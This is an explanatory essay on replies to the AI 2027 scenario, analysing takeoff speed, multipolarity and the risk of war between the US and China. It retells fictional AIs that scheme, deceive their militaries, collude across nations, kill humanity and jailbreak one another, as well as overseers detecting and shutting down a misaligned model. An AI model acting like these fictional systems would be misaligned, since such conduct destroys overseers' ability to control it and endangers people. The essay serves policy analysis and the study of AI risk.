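# Alternatives to the AI 2027 scenario: slower progress, many AI powers, and the prospects for war and agreement

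## What does AI 2027 depict, and what do the replies change?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The story follows, month by month, an American and a Chinese company racing to build superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task). In one ending, AI kills almost everybody in 2030. In the other, humans survive, and a small committee of American officials and executives controls the most powerful AI. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, millions of people have read it, including US vice president JD Vance. Many later writers on the future of AI have framed their own views as answers to it.

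Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then scrapping the draft and starting again. They aimed for predictive accuracy and told readers not to take either ending as advice. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario online, invited readers to debate and counter it, and planned to give out thousands in prizes for the best alternatives.

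A counter-scenario is a published account of the future that changes one or more of the main assumptions of *AI 2027*. It can be a forecast, an illustration or a recommendation. A forecast describes what its author expects. An illustration shows what could follow from an assumption, whether or not that assumption is likely. A recommendation describes what its author would like companies and states to do.

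### The story up to October 2027

The fictional American company OpenBrain starts with a lead of three to nine months over its domestic rivals, and its executives bet on AI that does AI research. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 with a model named Agent-1, which means that one week of work improves algorithms as much as a week and a half would without AI's help. The multiplier covers only algorithms. About half of past progress came from more compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI, and using AI to do research does not speed up their supply. A tenfold multiplier therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

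In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its leading company, DeepCent, is some six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership begins to bring the country's best researchers into a collective under DeepCent and builds a guarded site for it at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party members already talk of blockading or invading Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips come from.

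In AI 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The agents use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4 per cent of the file from each, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because the Tianwan site has cut its outside connections, and both governments reposition military forces around Taiwan.

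From March onwards AI does most of the research. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, but the multiplier is only four because research is also limited by things other than programming. The multiplier reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September, when Agent-4 arrives. Accelerating progress of this kind, which results when AI does the research that improves AI, is called an intelligence explosion.

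War planning becomes explicit in August, when the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres physically, as a last resort if America's lead is threatened. American companies together hold 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, while China holds 10 per cent. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, but without success, because officials in Washington would rather lengthen their lead.

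OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those its developers intended. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. A committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is still two months behind, and the story branches on that decision.

### Two endings without a war

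In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, who fears American power and now misaligned AI too, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop while he is winning, and he sides with them.

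During 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, privately agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries build up vast arsenals of drones, missiles and interceptors. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the build-up and replace both AIs with Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together. Consensus-1 is supposed to serve both nations, but it serves its misaligned designers, which never intended to fight each other. In mid-2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

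The slowdown ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote second, begins with a committee voting 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Engineers cut the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, catch the copies contradicting one another, and shut the model down. They replace it with a weaker one whose reasoning people can read. The United States loses its lead, and by December 2027 it and China have AIs of similar ability. Meanwhile, the president has used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over industry, to transfer the compute of OpenBrain's domestic rivals to the company. OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as China's DeepCent, so China expects to fall hopelessly behind. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one.

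Diplomats consider a deal, and with it the problem of verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is keeping its word:

- Spies and satellites could look for forbidden training runs, though a well-hidden server might escape them.
- Both sides could switch off their chips under inspection, which is easy to check and extremely expensive.
- Each side could register its chips with the other and fit them with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing.
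- Officials could submit to AI-powered lie detectors, if anyone manages to build good ones and politicians accept them.

Some cheating would be tolerable in the short run, because a hidden site with 5 per cent of a country's former compute could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. The authors think an aggressive scheme of this sort could work technically, but in their scenario the talks fail for political reasons. Neither government wants to be seen to give in, and neither quite believes that the devices can guarantee the other's honesty.

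In February 2028 the president decides to try to win outright, while China makes vague threats of war, possibly nuclear. The two countries reach a deal in July, but their AIs write it. DeepCent-2, which is misaligned, offers to sell out China to the American model Safer-4, which is loyal to its owners. The two AIs divide the resources of space in proportion to their strength and draw up a decoy treaty for the public and the Chinese leadership. Both countries then replace their chips, in step so that neither gains by backing out halfway, with new ones that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI. The threat of war recedes, and in 2030 the AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government.

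War threatens repeatedly in *AI 2027* but never breaks out. The tensest moment is arguably December 2027, when the US and Chinese AIs are equal but the two countries' prospects differ. China's overtures for an agreement fail in August 2027 and again in both later branches of the story. Human negotiators never close a deal by themselves. Both treaties that succeed depend on superintelligences to design them, and in each case at least one of those AIs is betraying its own country. The story is weak evidence on whether governments could reach a deal earlier, because the failure of earlier talks reflects the writers' judgement about politics.

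Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, regards the race ending as the only realistic one of the two. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the second ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly concede this in a note in *AI 2027*, where they explain that the second ending was harder to write because the team was steering towards a good outcome from a difficult start. That ending is best read as a forecast of how humans would most likely stay in control, if they do.

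### Timeline and takeoff

Much of the argument over *AI 2027* concerns its dates, which depend on both the timeline and the takeoff. A timeline is the date by which AI reaches a given level of ability. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans, and it is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. In the scenario, the timeline for a superhuman coder (an AI that does the best engineer's programming work faster and more cheaply) is March 2027, and takeoff lasts nine months, with superintelligence appearing in December. Two people can agree that superhuman coders will arrive in 2030 but disagree about whether superintelligence will follow nine months or fifteen years later. One reply, *AI 2027 Thoughts*, doubts both the scenario's timeline and its takeoff speed. It suggests that 2030 is a more plausible date for the key decisions and that the intelligence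 explosion would be slower.

The authors had different levels of confidence in the scenario's takeoff speed and its timeline. The pace of takeoff in 2027 was roughly their median guess, and they thought a pace up to five times faster or slower was plausible, so the events of that year could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. For the timeline, 2027 was their mode, or most likely year. Kokotajlo and Lifland later explained that the authors' medians, the dates by which they thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a readable style, compared it in *Introducing AI 2027* to an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. The group has since moved its dates later and then earlier again.

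The most likely year comes before the median partly because of possible shocks, including war. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* post on media, reactions and criticism gives an example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 per cent chance of happening. The most likely story leaves out all three, since each will probably not happen. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so at least one delay is more likely than not. The percentages are only an example, but the same reasoning partly explains why *AI 2027* doesn't depict a Taiwan war, and the omission shouldn't be read as a forecast of peace.

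### Which assumptions the replies alter

The first counter-scenario appeared within days and covered these shocks. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), a stock market fall, conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of compute and push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Yitz keeps most of the technical assumptions but changes the politics, and calls the result semi-plausible and not the most likely path. The AI Futures Project replied that this could well happen, though perhaps not all of it at once.

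A deeper objection concerns the speed of takeoff. The technology writer Steve Newman called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. It says that if a fraction *f* of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can never go more than 1/*f* times faster. If 1 per cent of the work stays at its old pace, the limit is a hundredfold. The AI Futures Project estimates that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI researchers and about one with them, so even a small bottleneck would spoil the forecast. The group endorses an answer from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: once AI is better than the best humans at every research task, no task has to wait for a human, and the only serious bottleneck is compute for experiments. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman AI researcher might use a fixed amount of compute a hundred times better than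 the best employee does. Much of the dispute depends on that figure, which is extrapolated from the gap between median and top employees to a level well outside the human range.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects progress to slow for social reasons: start-ups become service companies, customers use compute that research needs, and the public turns hostile. The AI Futures Project agrees that these forces are real but replies that the intelligence explosion will take only about a year, mostly out of public view, and that investors will fund that year on the basis of private demonstrations. This reply depends on takeoff being that fast. If it took five or ten years, companies would need real customers and some public consent.

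Other replies change the number of leaders and the size of the lead. Harms objected to a single dominant American company and doubted that China would clearly fall behind. The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a leader, and that during an intelligence explosion a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability. In the scenario, once AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 50, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of progress every week, so a rival two months behind is missing some eight years of progress at the old pace. Such a lead could be a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. If the takeoff were slower, a two-month lead would matter little.

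The assumption of a single leader has held up less well than the others, even among people close to the scenario. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, apparently from the team, said they now saw the race as closer than the scenario depicts, but still expected one company to pull a couple of months ahead in a few years. AI Futures Project then published a counter-scenario to its own work, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind going into 2027. The result is a multipolar world, in which several companies, states or AI systems hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

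In *AI 2027*, AI ability quickly turns into power, and both governments treat a lead of months in the laboratory as a lead in war. Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, pointed out that the forecast relies on AI that succeeds at 80 per cent of its tasks, whereas an autonomous first strike in cyberspace, for example, would require better than 99 per cent. The fullest statement of this kind of doubt is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's diffusion into everyday use across an economy or an army to take decades. The AI Futures Project replied in one post that AI is profoundly abnormal, and wrote another on the common ground between the two camps.

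The last assumption concerns verification. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depicts a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a road map, not another prediction, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a recommendation to governments.

| Counter-scenario | Author and date | Main assumption changed | Kind |
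|---|---|---|---|
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Yitz, April 2025 | Political and economic shocks slow the growth of compute | Illustration |
| *Thoughts on AI 2027* | Max Harms, MIRI, spring 2025 | Several American companies compete; China is not clearly behind | Critique with fragments of forecast |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Ability turns into power slowly | Forecast and recommendation |
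| *Advanced AI: Possible futures* | Özcan and colleagues, July 2025 | Speed of progress and number of leading developers both vary | Illustration |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Two American rivals are one month behind the leader | Illustration |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Governments agree on a slowdown and can verify it | Recommendation |

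### The Centre for Future Generations study

Most of these replies change one assumption and follow a single path. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to cover the range of possible paths. Their scenarios differ along two axes. One is whether AI that automates research drives fast growth in ability or progress stays gradual. The other is whether development is centralised under a dominant actor or decentralised among several competitors. They describe each scenario's position on these axes as approximate.

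The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI runs short of good data and settles into narrow uses, which leads either to a calm "bright winter" or to a wave of cybercrime using freely available models. Progress is also gradual in Big AI, but a few American companies end up in control. The other three scenarios assume faster progress. In Diplomacy, a major AI accident interrupts development, leading to either a licensed utopia or an unstable pause. Arms Race ends either in open war, with an invasion of Taiwan, or in a long rivalry without direct conflict. In Takeoff, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, and in one ending development spreads across more companies and countries.

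The Centre for Future Generations team listed 25 factors, cut them to nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold or whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with comments from 20 experts. Two of the experts, Kokotajlo and Lifland, had written *AI 2027*, so the two projects are not fully independent. The team chose not to assign probabilities, so the fact that one of the ten endings is a war does not imply a one-in-ten chance of war.

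One of the nine questions is whether any developer is a clear front-runner, which the team defined as having a lead of at least a year. OpenBrain, the leading developer in *AI 2027*, would not qualify, because its lead is only months long up to the branch point. That lead looks decisive only because takeoff is so fast. The importance of a lead therefore depends on takeoff speed, which makes the two variables less independent than a chart with two axes suggests.

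The team first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, and added the ending without direct war after experts argued that states might act with more restraint. It also discarded every combination in which the United States and China race for strategic advantage while AI research remains unautomated, because it judged that AI would not become a top security priority without explosive gains. So in the Plateau, talk of an arms race has largely faded by early 2027. Slower progress may make rivals calmer, but the study assumes this rather than showing it, and the claim needs a separate argument.

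## Why would the speed of progress or the number of AI powers affect the risk of war?

The usual argument that slower AI progress makes war less likely comes from bargaining theory, a branch of international relations that treats war as a failed negotiation. War destroys lives and wealth, so if two states could foresee how a war between them would end, both would gain by agreeing to something like that outcome in advance. Bargaining theory tries to explain why they sometimes fight anyway.

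*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might go to war. The first is hidden information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has reason to exaggerate both, so the rival has to guess how much to offer. A generous offer is more likely to keep the peace but gives up more, so a sensible government will often offer less than would make peace certain, and sometimes it will offer too little. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger.

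Fearon also allowed for prizes that nobody can divide, such as a holy place. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that disputes over such prizes are commitment problems too. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war, and both would do better than if they fought. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand the prize over.

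AI makes the information problem worse however fast it progresses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore each expect to win the same war. The speed of progress matters most for the commitment problem.

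### When a rising power cannot buy peace

Preventive war is war begun by a side that expects to be weaker later. Suppose two states are dividing something that yields one unit of benefit every year, forever. The rising state would win a war with probability q₁ this year and q₂ from next year on. A war would settle ownership permanently, but the declining state would lose c_A units of benefit per year from the fighting and the rising state would lose c_B. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, is today's value of a unit that arrives next year.

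If the declining state fights now, it can expect 1 − q₁ − c_A a year. If it waits, the best it can hope for is the whole unit this year and, from next year, everything except what the rising state could get by fighting, which is q₂ − c_B. The rising state may promise more than that, but nobody should believe it, because it could break the promise and fight. So the declining state prefers war when

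(1 − q₁ − c_A) / (1 − δ) > 1 + δ(1 − q₂ + c_B) / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(q₂ − c_B) > q₁ + c_A.

The right side is the largest share the declining state would give up to avoid a war today. The left side is the smallest share, in today's terms, that the rising state will end up with if there is no war today. When the left side is larger, no deal can hold, even if both governments know all the numbers. This is a special case of Powell's general condition, under which bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states save by not fighting. If the two states care about the future as much as the present, the condition is that the shift, q₂ − q₁, exceeds the combined costs of war.

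Suppose both costs are 0.1 and δ is 0.95. If the rising state's chance of victory jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 in a single year, the left side is 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.665 and the right side is 0.4, so the declining state attacks. If the same rise is spread over five annual steps of 0.1, the left side is smaller than the right at every step, from 0.285 against 0.4 at the first to 0.665 against 0.8 at the last, so the condition for peace always holds. This is the usual argument that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one.

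The stepwise test understates the risk from slow progress, though, because it assumes that the declining state looks only one year ahead. If it can foresee all five steps, it knows that in five years the rising state will be able to secure 0.7 a year. Discounted over five years, that is worth about 0.54 today, which is still more than 0.4, so the declining state should attack at the start. Krainin (2015) found more generally that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. With the numbers used here, a steady rise from 0.3 to 0.8 would have to take about eleven years for peace to be possible throughout. Cutting the rise into monthly steps would not help, since discounting depends on the time that passes, not the number of steps.

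The numbers are invented, but they give some reason for caution about the counter-scenarios. The AI Futures Project thought the events of 2027 could plausibly take up to five years, which is still too fast in this example, though a takeoff lasting decades would be slow enough. If the takeoff lasts longer than five years but less than decades, slower progress has to reduce the danger in some other way, for instance by giving the declining state time to catch up, or by making the future so hard to predict that nobody acts on a forecast.

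Some evidence suggests that smaller shifts in power are safer in practice. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in a laboratory. In each stage the rising side made an offer and the declining side either accepted it or fought. The rising side's odds of winning a war improved between the stages. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller. A two-stage game cannot show what happens when a shift is drawn out over many years, and its players have less at stake than a government does. But some large shifts have also ended without war. Britain gave up influence in the Western Hemisphere as American power grew in the nineteenth century, and Japan's rapid economic growth ended peacefully.

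### Can the rising side reassure its rival?

A rising state can try to avoid being attacked by making itself less threatening. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why such a state does not limit its future strength, as states have done by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. Philipp Fuerst argues in an Emory University dissertation that power shifts are generally less dangerous than scholars believe because reassurance is common and effective.

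*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise would be hard to make credible. A promise is credible if the state making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could gain so much that an ordinary penalty, such as a damaged reputation, would hardly matter. A financial penalty that looks enormous now might look trivial after AI has multiplied the economy. Even if Chinese leaders believed the present American government, they would have to believe later governments too, and people who have never held such power might want different things once they had it.

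Patell and Guest distinguish promises backed by penalties from what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make attacking a rival's survival difficult or impossible. Foreclosure guarantees would solve the commitment problem more directly, but several of the mechanisms that might work best depend on technology that does not exist. Patell and Guest see more hope in a rival's doubts. The rival may be unsure that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use one aggressively. The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case a promise has to hold only until then.

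Doubt could change the declining state's decision in the example above. Suppose the state isn't sure that the jump from 0.3 to 0.8 will happen, and expects power to stay where it is otherwise. It should then attack only if it thinks the chance of the jump is above about 44 per cent. A government that sees a one-in-four chance of an intelligence explosion next year would wait, although it would still have reason to worry.

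### Who attacks, and when?

The declining side in the model is whichever side expects its position to get worse, which may be the stronger one. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, that side is China, because it has far less compute. If China were about to catch up, the United States would be the declining side. That fear is behind the fictional White House's plan to attack Chinese data centres.

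The state leading in AI may be the more likely attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war to be low, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

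Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later version of the paper:

- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- how far leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Clark adds that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind may feel it still has time to catch up. AI research could progress very fast while the military balance shifted slowly, and only a shift in that balance counts as a change in q.

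A very fast takeoff might leave no time for a preventive war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, whereas a sudden leap, perhaps from a breakthrough in algorithms, might take it by surprise. So slower progress does not necessarily mean a lower risk of war. If superintelligence arrived within a week, a rival would have a strong motive to attack but little opportunity. Over a year it would have both, and over thirty years it would have plenty of opportunity but much less motive. In the nine-month takeoff of *AI 2027*, a rival would have both motive and opportunity, and the same might be true of a takeoff lasting two or three years.

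Secrecy can lower or raise the risk of war. A government that hides its progress may avoid provoking an attack, since a rival cannot respond to a shift it doesn't see. But the rival also cannot conclude from a lack of evidence that no breakthrough is coming. It may attack to stop a breakthrough that was never going to happen or, as Rendall and colleagues warn, enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its forces.

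### Nuclear weapons and mistaken beliefs

The strongest reason to doubt that AI will lead to a preventive war is that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. In the model, nuclear weapons increase each side's losses from war. With the one-year jump from 0.3 to 0.8, peace becomes possible once those losses reach about 0.24 for each side, roughly a quarter of the value of the prize. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that. Nuclear weapons may also limit how far power can shift.

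Fearon defends this second point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that AGI is unlikely to give a country either a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the network. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the loser of the AI race has less to fear than *AI 2027* implies, and so less reason to start a war over it.

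Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks as harmless as training a computer model. They also doubt that an attack on a rival's AI programme would succeed, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Still, they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Patell and Guest point out that a government might accept the risk of nuclear escalation if it believed its country's survival was at stake.

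The risk of war therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, fear that a rival is close to achieving one could still prompt an attack. So a slow takeoff that leaders mistake for a fast one is dangerous, and may carry a greater risk of war than a fast takeoff they ignore. As Clark observes, convincing governments that powerful AI is coming could itself make a preventive attack more likely. This is not a good reason to keep governments ignorant, because a government that disbelieves in superintelligence will not prepare for misaligned AI either.

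### Could faster progress be safer?

In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues, contrary to the usual advice, that faster progress could reduce the risk of war. She sees the main danger in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the ambiguous period and leave less time for a misjudgement.

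Kreps thinks AGI would also help afterwards, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an adversary might interpret a blockade or a new weapon. If rival governments ran separate simulations under shared rules, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

The argument depends on two assumptions that Kreps states. She assumes moderate transparency, with enough published test results and signs of computing use for governments to follow one another's progress. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to being right, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten.

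Transparency is the weaker of the two assumptions. Kreps concedes that it presents a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. A state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may fall behind. Brundage adds that a fast race encourages companies to neglect safety. He notes that they now often give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. The collection's editors think the choice between Kreps and Brundage depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely, and a faster race seems unlikely to make rivals more open.

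There is also a theoretical objection to Kreps's case, which concerns hidden information. Removing uncertainty doesn't solve a commitment problem and can expose one. In Powell's example, the British government made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure how much he wanted, but as it became more certain, it concluded that he was an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. A state that became certain its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also choose to fight. Acceleration would shorten the period of ambiguity, but it would also make power shift faster. Kreps avoids this difficulty mainly by treating AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a weapon for whoever builds it first. She may be right about that kind of technology, but the commitment problem looks like the larger danger for the AI depicted in *AI 2027*.

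### What extra competitors do to a race

The best-known formal model of how the number of competitors affects an AI race is about accidents rather than war. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of care, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care, and an unsafe AI is a disaster for everyone. The teams may also feel enmity, meaning that they dislike losing even to a rival whose AI is safe.

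Under complete enmity, a team sees a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1 and all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's level of care can be no greater than its lead in skill over the runner-up. If it took more care, the runner-up could overtake it by taking less. The average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), so the chance of a safe outcome is one in three with two teams and one in six with five.

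If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each team settles on a level of care of 1/n, where n is the number of teams. The chance of safety therefore falls as teams are added, from one in two with two teams to one in five with five. More surprisingly, better information also makes disaster more likely, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows that taking slightly less care would put it in front. This complicates Kreps's proposal, since the openness that might prevent a military misjudgement could also tempt a runner-up to take less care.

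The model assumes that the first AI decides everything. If a takeoff lasted decades, coming second would matter less and there would be less pressure to skimp on care. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) criticises this first model for leaving out the incentives behind each player's decision to invest. In its own model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. When the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of accelerating, both countries tend to accelerate, and they can get stuck there even if both would gain by slowing down together. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

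Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds conflict to a similar framework, using a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. In many other games, repeated play helps cooperation because players can punish cheating later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology.

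Both RAND models have only two players, so they can explain why the United States and China might race or stop, but not what would change if India, a European bloc or another power joined them.

### Are several powers more likely to fight than two?

Scholars of international relations were arguing about how the number of great powers affects the risk of war long before AI. Kenneth Waltz held that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, because each knows its main opponent, watches it closely, and depends little on allies. With several, he argued, governments can misjudge who will side with whom, leave others to deal with a threat, or follow a reckless ally into a war. In 1964, Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that a world with more powers is more stable, because each has more relationships to look after and less attention to spare for any single quarrel, and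 because a rival on one issue may be a partner on another.

Two powers form one pair that could go to war, and five powers form ten, so five would be much more dangerous if every pair were as dangerous as the original one. Deutsch and Singer claim that the risk in each pair falls as the number of powers rises. The overall risk then depends on whether it falls fast enough to offset the added pairs. The Cold War is weak evidence about the effect of numbers alone, because the two great powers that avoided direct war both had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it.

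IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, explains that in bargaining theory, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. On that view, a world with five AI powers isn't inherently more likely to go to war than a world with two. The number of powers matters if it makes information worse or promises harder to keep.

Having more AI powers probably makes it harder for governments to judge one another's strength, since each has more programmes to watch and more possible coalitions to worry about. A change of alliance can also shift the balance of power suddenly, even when the technology is moving slowly. But preventive war becomes less attractive, because attacking one rising rival achieves less if two others carry on, and it leaves the attacker weaker against both of them, which amounts to a higher c_A. Promises may also be more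 credible. Patell and Guest note that states usually hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings. That works better when the other states can still respond to a broken promise, as they could in a multipolar world but might not be able to after one country had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

The risk of war may be highest while the world is moving from one AI power to two or more. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies suggests this, because a leader has a monopoly to defend only while it is the sole AI power. If several countries reached AGI at about the same time, none would have a monopoly to defend. If they reached it one after another, the first could have that motive until the second caught up, however many AI powers there were later.

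More AI companies do not necessarily mean more AI powers. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain's two close competitors are also American. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. The Chinese government might similarly see three American laboratories a month apart in AI development as one very strong opponent.

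## What happens if AI progress slows or stalls?

Alternative scenarios delay the events of *AI 2027* by a few months to several decades. In some, the technology is harder to improve, which gives the United States and China less to fight over. In others, an economic collapse or a war slows progress. The scenarios in which war causes the slowdown are not evidence that slow progress prevents war.

### A delay of a few months

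Max Harms makes the smallest change in his reply, which MIRI published as his personal view. He thinks humans will most likely lose control of the Earth in 2028 rather than late 2027. In his version, the early AI agents arrive roughly on schedule, but Agent-4, which *AI 2027* places in September 2027, finishes training around the end of that year.

Several bottlenecks cause the delay. Combining the work of huge numbers of AIs takes more and more compute. Some of the AIs start to jailbreak one another, talking each other out of their rules, and the rebellion spreads. Harms also expects trouble around Taiwan to disrupt chip supplies, and wonders whether political chaos will discourage foreign engineers from moving to America.

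The contest with China becomes closer if AI progress slows. Harms expects Chinese leaders to be content at first to follow closely behind, using spies to collect algorithms but not risking those spies on a theft of model weights. If the government then pools the country's laboratories, China could catch up with the United States by August 2027 or even take the lead, because better algorithms would make up for its shortage of chips. American companies would still be competing with one another, partly out of distrust. By October, the White House might respond to reports of a Chinese lead by forcing them to work together.

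Harms thinks it "decently likely" that China will have at least blockaded Taiwan by August 2027, and he says an invasion might follow in October. He expects President Trump to back off but also raises the possibility of a great-power war in which naval fighting turns nuclear and millions die. He gives no probability for either outcome. A delay of a few months is much too short to weaken the motive for preventive war, and in Harms's account a blockade is one cause of the delay.

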